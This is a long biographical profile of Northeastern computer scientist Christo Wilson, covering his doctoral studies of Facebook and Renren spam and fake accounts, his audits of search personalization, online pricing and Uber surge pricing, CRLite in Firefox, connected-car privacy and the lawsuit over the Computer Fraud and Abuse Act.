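# Christo Wilson: from research on social networks to auditing algorithms

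## Education, posts, teaching and main collaborators

Christo Wilson is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. He studies how the algorithms behind search engines, online shops, ride-hailing apps and hiring software affect people. Much of this work consists of algorithm audits. Wilson defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether a system works as its makers say and whether it has hidden problems that could lead to unfairness or bias. He has in mind systems with consequential uses, such as hiring, banking, policing and access to public resources.

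Suppose a travel website promises every customer the same price for the same room. An auditor could search for one hotel on a phone and a laptop at the same moment and compare the prices. If they differ, the promise is false. If they match but the phone user finds the expensive hotels at the top of the list, the site has kept its promise but still has a problem that neither customer could notice alone.

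As is usual, the auditor in this example never sees the site's code. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Wilson is a faculty associate, describes algorithmic auditing as the use of experiments to measure "black-box" systems. Wilson has also gathered evidence in other ways. As a doctoral student, he worked from records of whole social networks. At Northeastern, he and his colleagues set up test accounts (accounts or simulated users that researchers control) and recorded what a service showed them. They have also recruited volunteers and observed what those volunteers saw and did online, and once a hiring company, pymetrics, let them examine its system from the inside.

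### From Santa Barbara to Northeastern

Wilson took all his degrees at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The CV on his website lists a bachelor's degree in creative studies with an emphasis on computer science (2002 to 2006), a master's in computer science (2006 to 2007) and a doctorate under Ben Y. Zhao (2008 to 2012). His thesis was on spam and Sybils, which are fake accounts, usually many controlled by one person.

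Wilson did two internships at Microsoft Research during his doctorate, in Cambridge, England, in 2010 and in Redmond, Washington, in 2011. With his Cambridge mentor, Thomas Karagiannis, and two others, he wrote a paper on delivering data-center traffic before its deadline, which won an honorable mention at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. He trained as an engineer and had no degree in law or social science, and much of his later work depended on finding collaborators who had one.

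Northeastern hired him in 2012 as an assistant professor in what is now the Khoury College of Computer Sciences. In 2013 he co-authored his first study of a deployed algorithm, which measured personalization in web search. The National Science Foundation gave him about half a million dollars in 2016, through its program for early-career faculty, to develop methods and tools for auditing algorithms. He became an associate professor in 2018, won a Sloan Fellowship in 2019, spent a sabbatical year at the Berkman Klein Center and became a full professor in 2024.

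### Teaching and degree programs

Most of the courses on Wilson's CV are about networks and systems. His first course, in fall 2012, was Fundamentals of Computer Networks, with 67 students. He was teaching it again in spring 2026. Between 2015 and 2023 he taught nine sections of Network and Distributed Systems to about 600 students. The college gave him its best teacher award in 2015.

In the fall of 2013, Wilson and Alan Mislove, a colleague in computer science, created and taught Social Computing, the course closest to Wilson's research. Twelve students enrolled, compared with 66 in the networks course they taught together that term. Wilson's CV does not list Social Computing again.

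Northeastern opened a bachelor's degree in cybersecurity in the fall of 2017, and Wilson directed it until 2023. He helped write the curriculum, and in the spring of 2018 he introduced the course Foundations of Cybersecurity, which he taught to about 400 students over five sections. He became associate dean for undergraduate programs in 2023 and associate dean of academic programs and student experience in 2026.

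### Ethics inside technical courses

In April 2019 the Mozilla Foundation picked Khoury College as a winner of its Responsible Computer Science Challenge, with a grant of about $148,000. Wilson announced in the *News* log on his website that he would work with the philosophers Ronald Sandler and John Basl on new ethics materials for the college's undergraduate classes.

Computer science programs have little room for a separate ethics course, few computer scientists are trained to teach one, and students often find such courses irrelevant. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023), by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues including Wilson, describes Northeastern's alternative to a separate course. A philosopher visits an existing technical course for one or two class periods and teaches a module that fits its subject. *Value Analysis Design* (Ricks,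 2023) lists the host courses, which include robotics, web development and Algorithmic Auditing.

The module in the machine learning course was about fairness. Students worked in small groups to try to define fair treatment and fair outcomes. They then played an online game that had them design a fair hiring procedure, and discussed whether any group's procedure had met both standards. In the next class they learned to identify the people a technology affects, directly or indirectly, and where their interests conflict. For homework they applied this to an imaginary algorithm for university admissions.

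The modules address beliefs that the teachers kept encountering in many students: that technology is a neutral tool and its users bear all the responsibility, that anything legal is morally acceptable, or that better engineering will eventually fix whatever goes wrong.

To find out whether the modules changed these attitudes, Kopec and colleagues surveyed students in the fall of 2021 in seven sections of five courses, including Foundations of Cybersecurity. The sections had 416 students in total. Students rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5 before the first session and again after the last. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance but had no comparison group of students who went without a module. More than 300 students answered each survey, and 189 matched pairs of surveys remained after the researchers excluded students who rushed, missed every session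 or filled in the wrong forms.

| Statement, paraphrased | Hoped-for change | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | up | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | up | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | down | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from other disciplines | up | 4.54 | 4.61 |
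| Before college I was sure I wanted to major in computing | none | 3.63 | 3.71 |

All four attitudes improved, and the first three changes were statistically significant. The last row records how sure students were before college, which a module cannot change, so the researchers expected no movement there. But the average rose by 0.08, as much as for the second statement and slightly more than for the fourth. When the researchers compared the attitudes with this drift, only the first and third changes remained significant. This was partly because most students had little room to improve. Before the module began, 64% had already given the second statement the highest possible score.

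On average, students agreed that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) and had motivated them to deal with ethical problems in their careers (4.03). They tended to disagree that it had made them better programmers (2.58), which is some evidence that they were not just being polite.

This is decent evidence that two class periods can shift a couple of attitudes in the short run. It is much weaker evidence of lasting change, since the second survey closed within two weeks of the final session, and Kopec and colleagues call for longer studies. Ricks, who taught many of the modules and co-authored the evaluation, acknowledged in his 2023 slides that outcomes are hard to assess and that students may not remember the method after a session or two.

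### Mislove, Lazer and Robertson

Alan Mislove is the colleague whose work overlaps most with Wilson's. The two taught together and wrote about twenty refereed papers together between 2013 and 2022, on web search, online prices, Uber and website security. They were also plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the federal computer crime law, which they feared could make some kinds of audit illegal.

David Lazer, a political scientist at Northeastern, co-authored the 2013 search study. A year later, he, Mislove and Wilson won a National Science Foundation grant of more than $700,000 to make personalization on the web more transparent. His influence is clearest in the recurring questions about news and partisanship in the later search audits. He and Wilson also help lead the National Internet Observatory, which collects data from volunteers.

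Lazer and Wilson jointly advised Ronald Robertson as a doctoral student from 2016 to 2021, and his thesis was on partisanship in web search. He was first author on several of the group's search audits and, with Wilson, published a set of software tools for auditing web search in 2020. The collaboration continued after his doctorate, with four joint papers in 2024 alone.

Wilson also helped found a conference for this kind of research, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It first met, under its original name FAT*, at New York University on February 23 and 24, 2018. FAccT grew out of several smaller workshops, and Wilson had served on the program committees of two of them.

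Sources differ on Wilson's role in the first FAccT conference. His Northeastern University faculty profile, *Christo Wilson*, lists him as co-general chair. The conference's own list of organizers confirms his CV's account instead, naming Solon Barocas of Cornell as the only general chair and Wilson and Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College as chairs of the program committee. According to FAccT (2018), the committee's 46 members selected 17 papers and six tutorials. Measurement and algorithm audits had their own track from the start. Wilson served on the conference's executive committee until 2021 and then on its steering committee until 2024.

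### Security and privacy work beside the audits

Wilson continued his research on security and privacy throughout this period. Of that work, CRLite, which is now part of the Firefox browser, probably reaches the most people.

CRLite addresses a weakness in how browsers verify the identity of websites. A secure site presents a certificate, a signed file in which an outside organization vouches for the site's identity. Sometimes that organization has to revoke a certificate early, for instance because a thief has copied the site's secret key, and browsers need to find out. In the older method, the browser checks with the issuer when the user visits the site, which takes time and reveals to the issuer which site the user is visiting. CRLite packs all the revocations into a file small enough to send to every browser, which can then check certificates without contacting the issuer.

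The original design does this with a stack of Bloom filters, which are very compact records of sets. A Bloom filter matches every member of its set, but it sometimes matches non-members too. CRLite's servers put the revoked certificates into a first filter and run all the known valid certificates through it. Any valid certificate that the first filter wrongly flags goes into a second filter. The servers then check the second filter for errors in the same way, and keep adding filters until no errors are left. In this form, a revocation takes up less than one byte.

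James Larisch, then a Northeastern undergraduate, was the first author of the 2017 paper on CRLite, and his co-authors included Wilson and Mislove. The system won an innovation award from the engineering society IEEE that year. Getting it into a browser took much longer. According to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began to build CRLite in 2020 but failed because even the compressed data was too large to store and distribute. In 2022 Mike Hamburg presented a more efficient way to store it, which Mozilla's developers turned into a new format called the clubcard.

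According to *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025), clubcards are on average 54% smaller than stacked Bloom filters holding the same data. A browser downloads 6.7 megabytes every 22 days and about 27 kilobytes every six hours in between. In tests on an early-release version of Firefox, the data covered 93% of the certificates users came across, and a key measure of network performance improved by about 15%. Mozilla says comparable systems in other browsers hold only a small fraction of all revocations.

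Desktop users got CRLite in 2025, though reports differ on the version. Feisty Duck expected it in Firefox 137, in April, while Neowin's *Firefox CRLite boosts security and privacy without compromise* gives Firefox 142. Wilson's group and its partners developed the idea, and Hamburg and Mozilla's engineers contributed a great deal to the version people use. Wilson and Larisch wrote a 2026 paper on the deployment with one of those engineers, John Schanck, and four others.

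Wilson has more recently turned to connected cars. In *Investigating the Datafication of Your Car*, Gillespie and Wilson (2024) called cars the next frontier in consumer data collection, after the "smart" devices that earlier research had found to have poor privacy practices. Sarah Gillespie is one of Wilson's doctoral students. On September 29, 2026, Northeastern researchers and the nonprofit Consumer Reports released a much bigger study. In *About Me*, Wilson lists it among his group's recent work and calls it the largest to date on data privacy in connected vehicles. WRKO's *Cars feeding data to tech companies* (2026) names David Choffnes, another of Wilson's frequent co-authors at Northeastern, as the project's lead.

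The researchers examined 21 recent vehicles from 19 brands and 30 phone apps for such cars. Smalley (2026) reports in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* that 28 of the 30 apps shared data with at least one outside advertising or analytics firm, and seven sent out information that identifies a person, such as a name, an email address or a precise location. Four General Motors apps and those of Honda, Nissan and Lincoln sent the car's identification number together with a location or an email address. A data broker could use that combination to reconstruct one person's driving.

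The figures for the cars themselves are less certain. James (2026), in *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies*, reports that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted a third party, while WRKO reports that all of them did. Smalley refers to 19 out of 21 manufacturers, which looks like a mistake if the cars came from only 19 brands.

Carmakers replied that drivers opt in to the sharing, and many added that they bar some recipients from using or selling the data independently. Consumer Reports countered that drivers often don't know what they are agreeing to, and that some companies warn that a car may not work if its owner opts out. After Consumer Reports told Honda about the findings, the company ordered one of its analytics vendors to delete the location data it had received and stop passing such data on.

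## Doctoral research on social networks, spam and fake accounts

When Wilson began his doctorate in 2008, Facebook was growing quickly and computer scientists were designing security systems that relied on its users' friendships. They reasoned that people befriend people they trust, so a list of friends could help a computer decide whose email to let through or which accounts belong to real people. Social scientists doubted this, since people also collect online contacts to display status. Facebook's privacy rules had mostly kept researchers from collecting its profiles, so they had little data to settle the question.

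Wilson and his adviser, Ben Zhao, spent the next four years gathering such data, first from Facebook and then from social networks in China.

### Friends who never interact

In *User Interactions in Social Networks and their Implications*, Wilson, Boe and colleagues (2009) carried out what they believed was the first large-scale study of Facebook. They accessed profiles through its "regional networks", such as London or Australia, to which most users belonged. Anyone could join one, and by default members could see each other's profiles.

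The researchers wrote a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically and saves them. It started from 50 random users in a network and followed links from friend to friend until it found nobody new. Between March and May 2008 it covered the 22 largest regional networks and saved more than 10 million profiles, about 56% of the members. It missed the rest for reasons such as stricter privacy settings or the lack of a chain of friends leading to them. To check that the starting points made no difference, the researchers ran five simultaneous crawls of the San Francisco network, starting from between 50 and 5,000 users. The largest and smallest crawls differed by only 242 users out of about 169,000.

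Wilson and colleagues built two kinds of graph from these profiles. In a friendship graph, a line joins any two users who are Facebook friends. An interaction graph has the same users but keeps a line only if the pair interacted at least *n* times within a period *t*. An interaction was a comment on a photo or a post on a friend's "wall", the message board on each profile. The researchers set *n* to 1 and varied *t* from two months to Facebook's whole history.

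In an invented group of six people, Ana is friends with Ben, Cara and Dev, Ben is also friends with Eli, and Cara with Fay. The friendship graph therefore has five lines. Over the past year, only three pairs have written to each other: Ana and Ben, Ben and Eli, and Cara and Fay. With *n* = 1 and *t* = one year, the interaction graph has only those three lines, and Dev is connected to no one.

The real graphs shrank in much the same way. For about 90% of users, a fifth of their friends accounted for 70% of their interactions. Nearly all users had interacted with no more than 60% of their friends. In San Francisco, where the researchers recorded daily activity in October 2008, adding friends made up about 45% of activity and commenting only about 10%.

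This matters for a system like Reliable Email, which lets messages from friends and friends of friends skip the spam filter. If a criminal takes over Ana's account, the spam gets through to all five of the others when the system uses the friendship graph, but only to Ben and Eli when it uses the interaction graph. Wilson and colleagues simulated such attacks on the Facebook data. On the friendship graph, spam quickly reached 90% of users as the number of spammers grew. Using an interaction graph cut its spread by 40% when there were few spammers and by 20% when there were many. The simulation counted only spam, but a shorter list of trusted senders would presumably also help fewer genuine emails past the filter.

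SybilGuard, a system for detecting fake accounts, did worse on the interaction graphs than on the friendship graph. To check a stranger, it traces one long path from friend to friend starting at the user and another starting at the stranger, and accepts the stranger if the paths cross. Fake accounts should have few real friends, so their paths should rarely reach the rest of the network. On the friendship graph, nearly all paths crossed once they were 1,200 steps long. On the interaction graphs, many never crossed, so SybilGuard would have rejected real people.

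Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that wall posts and photo comments are an incomplete record of a relationship. In this data, two friends who only send private messages appear never to interact. *Understanding Latent Interactions in Online Social Networks* (Jiang, Wilson and colleagues, 2013) later examined visits to other people's profiles, one kind of contact the first study had missed, using data from Renren, a Chinese network much like Facebook.

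### Spam from stolen accounts

A second crawl of Facebook, in spring 2009, supplied the data for a study of spam. *Detecting and Characterizing Social Spam Campaigns* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2010) covered 187 million wall posts that about 3.5 million users in eight regional networks had received since the start of 2008.

Spammers vary their wording and disguise web addresses, for instance by spelling out "dot", so searching for a single phrase would not have caught them. The researchers kept the 2.08 million posts that contained a web address and linked any two that led to the same address or had nearly identical text, which produced 1.4 million groups. They treated a group as suspicious if at least five accounts had sent its messages and the median gap between messages was at most 90 minutes. Only 297 groups met both conditions.

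Those groups contained about 213,000 posts. Gao and colleagues checked the addresses against blacklists, followed redirects and searched the text for words such as "viagra". They confirmed 94% of the posts as malicious and counted the rest as false alarms. They could not count all the spam they had missed, but their method missed nine of the 1,012 disguised addresses in the full data.

The confirmed spam came to about 200,000 posts from 57,000 accounts. That is about one in 900 wall posts, but nearly one in ten of those with a web address. The spammers typically offered free ringtones or told readers that someone had a crush on them. About 70% of the spam posts led to phishing sites, which trick people into handing over passwords or signing up for paid services. The spam peaked at 3 a.m. local time, when the account owners were probably asleep.

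Gao and colleagues concluded that more than 97% of the accounts were real ones that criminals had taken over. This figure is less solid than the others because it rests on 200 accounts that the researchers read by hand, 194 of which showed normal conversations with friends. They also found that just under 20% of all the spamming accounts had posted only spam, so up to a fifth could have been fake. Even on that estimate, most of the spam came from stolen accounts, so its recipients saw a message from someone they knew.

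The data did not include spam that people had already deleted from their walls. Researchers lost this means of access to Facebook soon afterwards, when the company dropped regional networks in late 2009.

### Fake accounts on Renren

Unlike a stolen account, a fake one starts without friends and has to gain them. To study how fake accounts do this, Wilson worked with researchers at Peking University and with Renren, which then had 120 million users. The company gave the team full access to its user data and server logs and let them test their software on the live site.

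*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) defines Sybils as only those fake accounts created to send spam or invade people's privacy. This definition excludes pseudonyms and profiles that parents run for small children.

Renren supplied 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 ordinary accounts, and volunteers checked each one by hand. Sybils sent far more friend requests, and people accepted only 26% of them, compared with 79% for ordinary users. A Sybil's friends rarely knew each other, because it had sent requests to strangers. A simple rule based on these three signs caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary users. A more complex machine-learning model did about as well.

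Renren began using an adaptive version of the rule in August 2010 and had banned about 100,000 accounts with it by February 2011. Over two weeks in December, complaints equaled about 1.5% of bans, and almost half of them were from people trying to recover Sybils. Yang and colleagues treated the complaint rate as an upper limit on mistaken bans, which is fair only if most people who wrongly lose an account complain.

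The team then tested an assumption behind SybilGuard and similar systems, that Sybils form tight clusters because they befriend each other and few real people accept them. Yang and colleagues examined about 660,000 Sybils, including some 560,000 that Renren had caught with older methods. About 80% had no Sybil friends, although the paper's introduction gives a more cautious "more than 70%". A detector that looked for tight clusters would have missed even the largest connected group, because its 63,541 Sybils had about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to ordinary users.

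Even the links between Sybils seem to have been mostly accidental. They were scattered almost at random through each account's history, whereas an attacker who wanted fake accounts to vouch for each other would connect them before approaching real people. Yang and colleagues found a likely explanation in the software that spammers use to run Sybils. It looks for popular users to befriend, and these include successful Sybils. Since Sybils accept nearly every request, two of them can become friends without either owner noticing.

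The data included only Sybils that Renren had caught, which may have skewed the result. The new detector flagged accounts whose friends did not know each other, so it could have missed tight clusters. But most of the sample came from the older methods, such as keyword filters and user reports, so the new detector's blind spot is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) qualified their findings in a longer version of the paper. Sybils that were not friends with each other posted links to the same spam blogs at about the same time, which suggested that one attacker controlled them. The friendship graph did not show this coordination. The researchers also cautioned that Sybils on other networks might behave differently.

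People can be good at spotting fake profiles that software misses. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) showed people real and fake profiles from Facebook and Renren. Experts consistently scored close to the maximum, while paid online workers' scores varied widely.

### Paying people to post spam

Paid workers can also post spam, which makes it hard to catch with tools that look for automation. In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) called this "crowdturfing", a blend of crowdsourcing and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). A customer might order 100 fake restaurant reviews through a website. Workers post them and send in links or screenshots as proof, and the site pays those whose work the customer accepts.

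The two largest sites the researchers knew of, Zhubajie and Sandaha, were in China and kept their past campaigns public. In September 2011 Wang and colleagues crawled the records of about 79,000 campaigns. Most workers earned 11 cents per accepted post, and nearly 70% had earned less than a dollar in total, while the top 5% took 80% of the money. The researchers put spending on the two sites at more than $4 million over five years, but the totals in their table add up to about $3.2 million.

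Crowdturfing also occurred outside China. It made up between 70% and 95% of campaigns on four smaller American sites, and 12% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which had rules against such jobs.

In October 2011 the researchers then paid for nine small campaigns of their own on Zhubajie, at $15 each, to advertise an iPhone dealer, a package tour to the Maldives and a free raffle. Workers posted the advertisements on the microblogging site Weibo, in chat groups on the messaging service QQ and on web forums. Each link led through the researchers' server, which recorded the click before sending the visitor to the real site.

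The chat groups brought in 509 clicks, Weibo 279 and the forums 46, even though the Weibo posts had a potential audience about five times that of the chat messages. The iPhone campaigns cost about 9 cents per click, compared with about 1 cent for ordinary display advertising at the time. The effect on sales is harder to judge. The tour company sold four trips in the month before the campaign, 11 on the day it started and none in the following month. Wang and colleagues thought the advertisements were the likely cause of the 11 sales, but all 11 trips went to two buyers.

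This was the doctoral study most like Wilson's later audits. The researchers sent advertisements through a working system and measured the results, instead of only collecting data that other people had left there. The products were real, but the recipients had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### The thesis and the limits of its data

Wilson brought the Facebook and Renren research together in his thesis, *Battling Spam and Sybils on the Social Web* (2012), which won an outstanding dissertation award from the university. He argued that designers of social systems should start from measurements of how people behave, because his own measurements had repeatedly contradicted earlier researchers' assumptions. He reported that the detector at Renren had by then caught and banned millions of Sybils.

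The Facebook studies used crawled data, the Sybil study used Renren's own records, and *Serf and Turf* combined crawling with a paid experiment. Crawling does not require the company's cooperation, but it reaches only what strangers can see and collects data on people without asking them. The Santa Barbara group said on its *Publications* page that it would share some of the Facebook data as anonymized graphs. The page also lists a 2010 paper by Wilson and others on moderating outsiders' access to social network data.

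Renren's records included rejected friend requests, the time each friendship began and individual clicks, none of which a crawler could have collected. But the researchers depended on the company's goodwill, and they kept the details of the adaptive detector secret to protect its security.

Wilson used several skills from these years in his later audits, though this connection is an inference. He had learned to collect very large amounts of data and to measure a service from the outside. He had also spent years studying accounts run by software, and he later ran automated accounts himself at Northeastern.

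But even detailed records of what users do cannot isolate what a platform's algorithm does. In the 2014 paper, about 61% of Sybils' clicks were friend requests sent through Renren's guide to popular users or its friend recommendations, compared with 8% for ordinary users. Yang and colleagues concluded that attackers were exploiting these features to find targets. The click data do not show how Renren's algorithm chose whom to recommend, or whether it would have suggested the same people to someone else. To find that out, a researcher has to compare what the system shows to accounts that are identical in all but one respect.

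## Experiments with test accounts on search engines, shops and Uber

Wilson began making such comparisons almost as soon as he joined Northeastern in 2012. He worked with Lazer, with Mislove, whose doctorate was also on social networks, and with Mislove's doctoral student Aniko Hannak, who was first author on the group's early audits.

They began with a popular worry that search engines' personalization could hide important information from people. The activist Eli Pariser warned of this in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He found that during the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got links to travel agencies. Google had said that it took account of a user's location, past searches and social connections, but outsiders didn't know how much this changed the results. In her thesis, *Personalization in Online Services*, Hannak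 (2016) also mentions press reports about filter bubbles and unfair pricing, and the lack of tools for checking them.

Wilson dates his work on filter bubbles to 2012 in his *Statement on Research* (2023). Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor explores the harms linked to algorithmic systems* (2023) reports that he has since compared auditing to a journalist's investigation of a politician. He believes people can't challenge a system they don't understand.

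### Separating personalization from noise

Two people can get different results for the same search for reasons unrelated to who they are. Google constantly updates its index, its data centers do not always return the same results, and it tests changes on some users. One search can also affect the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", Google included results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. This effect wore off after ten minutes.

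In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues worked out a way to remove this noise. They created Google accounts that differed in only one feature, such as the gender on the profile. A program ran the same 120 searches from every account at the same moment, waiting 11 minutes between searches, and repeated them every day for a week. It sent all the traffic to a single Google address and, unless location was the feature under test, made the accounts appear to be in the same place.

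Each experiment also included a control account, an exact duplicate of one of the others. Any difference between the results for these two accounts had to be noise.

Suppose researchers test the effect of location by searching for "garden chairs" from accounts A and B in Massachusetts and account C in California. Each search returns ten results. A and B have nine in common, so noise alone changes one result. A and C have only seven in common, so three differ. The researchers attribute one of these to noise and two, or 20% of the page, to location. They cannot tell which two, and one search could be a fluke, so they average over many searches and days.

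Hannak and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of results two lists share divided by the number of distinct results in both lists combined. Lists A and B share nine of 11 distinct results and score 0.82. Lists A and C share seven of 13 and score 0.54. Two lists with the same results score 1 even if the order differs, so the researchers measured changes in order separately.

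### What changed the search results

Before using test accounts to look for causes, Hannak and colleagues measured how much Google personalized real people's search results. They paid 200 workers on Mechanical Turk $2 each to run 80 searches through the researchers' server, which also ran each search from two new accounts at the same time. After subtracting noise, they found that personalization had changed 11.7% of the workers' results on average. They considered this a minimum because the setup required an unencrypted connection, on which Google turned off some personalization.

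Results near the top of the page changed least. The most personalized searches included store names, such as "gap" and "home depot", and political topics, such as "human rights". Results for factual questions such as "what is gout" changed very little.

In the experiments with test accounts, only logging in and location had a measurable effect. Logging in changed the order of the results. Location changed both the order and which results appeared, with an average Jaccard index of 0.91 between states. Replacing one result in ten gives 0.82, as in the example above, so 0.91 is closer to one replacement on every second page than to the difference of about one result per page that Hannak and colleagues describe.

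The age and gender on the profile made no measurable difference, and neither did the browser or operating system. The researchers also made accounts imitate 20 demographic groups, for instance by visiting websites popular with people who earned more than $150,000 a year. They were more surprised that these accounts got much the same results as accounts with no history.

Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) extended the study in a longer paper with the same title. They found more personalization on Bing, where it affected 15.8% of results for 100 real users, and detected none on DuckDuckGo, which promises not to personalize. To test the filter bubble more directly, they gave each of ten accounts on Google and on Bing a favorite news site. One account searched for news 24 times a day and clicked on Fox News whenever it appeared in the top ten. After 30 days, neither search engine ranked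 the accounts' favorites noticeably higher.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of Pariser's theory, in which a search engine learns which news source a person prefers and promotes it. The evidence comes from American searches in 2012 and 2013. Hannak and colleagues also stressed that their method can detect personalization but cannot prove its absence, since they could test only some features and some searches.

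A follow-up study examined location, which can stand in for race, income or political affiliation. As Hannak reports in her thesis, the researchers ran 240 searches from 59 points around the United States for 30 days. Results differed more as the distance between the points grew, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the search. When the search was for local businesses, four or five results per page differed between locations, while location had almost no effect on the results for more general terms.

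### Prices and hotel rankings

The group next studied online shops. As a member of the team explained in The Conversation, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2012 that Staples charged different prices depending on a customer's location, and that the travel site Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels. Nobody knew how common such practices were.

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues studied price discrimination and price steering in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). Price discrimination means showing people different prices for the same item. It is generally legal in the United States, and student discounts are a familiar example. Price steering means showing some people more expensive products, or putting those products higher on the page, without changing any price.

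The study covered ten large retailers, including Walmart and Home Depot, and six travel sites. As in the search study, the researchers recruited real people, 300 in total, and compared their results with those of two simultaneous control searches. Most sites showed price differences on fewer than 0.5% of products, but some differences were large. One participant saw a hotel room at $633 that cost $565 in both control searches. The researchers found some form of personalization on nine of the 16 sites, although the number given in the paper's introduction is eight.

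They then used test accounts to look for the causes. To give some accounts a purchase history, they reserved hotel rooms and rental cars that required no advance payment, and later canceled the reservations. Every night for a week, one account booked the most expensive option and another the cheapest, while two more only clicked on such options. They found causes on seven sites.

| Site | Who saw something different | What changed |
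|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logged-in members | Lower prices on some hotels (on Cheaptickets, about 5% of hotels, by $12 on average) |
| Travelocity | People using Safari on Apple mobile devices | Prices about $15 lower on about 5% of hotels |
| Expedia and Hotels.com | Randomly chosen groups of users | More expensive hotels near the top for some groups |
| Priceline | People who had clicked on or booked cheap hotels | A different order, unrelated to price |
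| Home Depot | People using phones | More expensive products; on Android, also slightly higher prices on about 6% of products |

Without control accounts, the researchers would probably have misread the results from Expedia. A control account and its duplicate never got the same hotels there, yet each consistently matched other accounts that had nothing obvious in common with it. Hannak and colleagues suspected that Expedia was randomly sorting visitors into groups and recognizing them by their cookies, the small files a site stores in the browser. As they had predicted, a test account that deleted its cookies after every request kept changing groups. Wilson suggested in Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* (2014) that a company may learn from such random grouping whether people book more expensive hotels when they see them first.

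Some of these findings are less sinister than the word "discrimination" implies. Orbitz openly labeled its members' discounts. Expedia assigned users to groups at random, so it was not picking out people it thought would pay more. Hannak and colleagues counted these cases as personalization because they included any difference that depended on something in the user's request, such as a cookie. They also acknowledged that Home Depot's results might come from a separately built mobile site rather than a deliberate pricing strategy.

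The researchers sent a draft to the companies and heard back from two. Orbitz confirmed the members' discounts but objected to the description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed the term. Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive tests on users. It denied discriminating on rental car prices, but could not explain the differences the researchers had found.

Wilson noted in his log that a White House report on big data cited the study in February 2015. A year later, the European Commission hired his group to help identify online price discrimination.

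### Uber's surge pricing

Uber raises its fares when demand is high by applying a "surge multiplier", so a $20 ride costs $30 at a multiplier of 1.5. The company says that this attracts more drivers and shortens waits by discouraging some passengers, but it did not publish the data outsiders needed to check this. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) collected their own data for *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*.

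Wilson and his colleagues wrote a program that imitated Uber's passenger app and ran 43 copies of it, each with its own account. The copies reported false locations that formed a grid over part of midtown Manhattan or downtown San Francisco. Every five seconds, Uber's server sent each copy the positions of the eight nearest cars, the estimated wait and the surge multiplier. The researchers gathered four weeks of data, and estimated supply by counting the cars on the map and demand by counting those that disappeared. The demand estimate is an upper limit, because some cars disappeared when their drivers stopped work.

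Chen and colleagues first checked that their own accounts did not distort the prices. They put all 43 copies in one quiet neighborhood at a time, in some cases at 4 a.m., and the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour. The copies also all received identical data, so people in the same place at the same time evidently saw the same price, which gave the researchers a baseline.

Uber divided each city into areas with separate surge multipliers, which it updated every five minutes. Most surges lasted less than five minutes. San Francisco had many more Uber cars than Manhattan but surged much more often. Surges attracted a few more cars and put off a lot of passengers, so they worked mainly by reducing demand. Chen and colleagues also found that passengers could get a much lower multiplier 10% to 20% of the time by using price differences between neighboring areas.

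In April 2015, people in the same area at the same moment no longer always saw the same multiplier. The researchers reported this to Uber, whose engineers confirmed that it was a bug.

According to Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor who makes tech company algorithms transparent recognized*, the fault led Uber to overcharge some customers, and the discovery prompted the company to start a blog about its pricing. The experiment itself did not show that Uber overcharged anyone, because the researchers recorded the prices Uber displayed but never ordered a ride.

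Wilson then ran more audits, with support from his 2016 National Science Foundation grant. That year he published studies of pricing algorithms on Amazon's marketplace and of online maps that show different international borders to different users. In 2017 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority published a report with his group on ride-hailing in the city.

### Ranked job candidates and AI answers

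In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Hannak, Ma and Wilson studied the websites that recruiters use to search for job candidates. They collected the rankings with a crawler and looked at where men and women appeared. This method shows how a site ranks real candidates, but it is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled experiment, because the researchers could not change a candidate's gender while keeping the rest of the resume the same. They had to account for other differences statistically.

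Google now often puts an AI Overview, an answer written by a language model, above its list of links. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2026), by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, including Hannak and Wilson, examined these answers and featured snippets, which are passages that Google takes from a web page and displays prominently. The researchers chose baby care and pregnancy as their test case, a subject on which bad advice can do harm. The 2013 study compared only which links people got and left open whether the information behind them differed, but an audit of AI answers has to examine the information itself.

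Wilson also lists a recent experiment in which such answers reduced the number of visitors a search engine sent to publishers without making searching any better for users.

### The risk of prosecution

Websites commonly forbid fake accounts and automated data collection in their terms of service. For years, American researchers who broke these terms could not be sure whether they were committing a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. On a broad reading, breaking a site's terms counted as exceeding authorized access.

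In the summer of 2016, Wilson and Mislove sued the federal government to overturn parts of the law, along with Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who had worked with Wilson on the study of online maps. The American Civil Liberties Union represented them. The case became known as *Sandvig v. Barr*.

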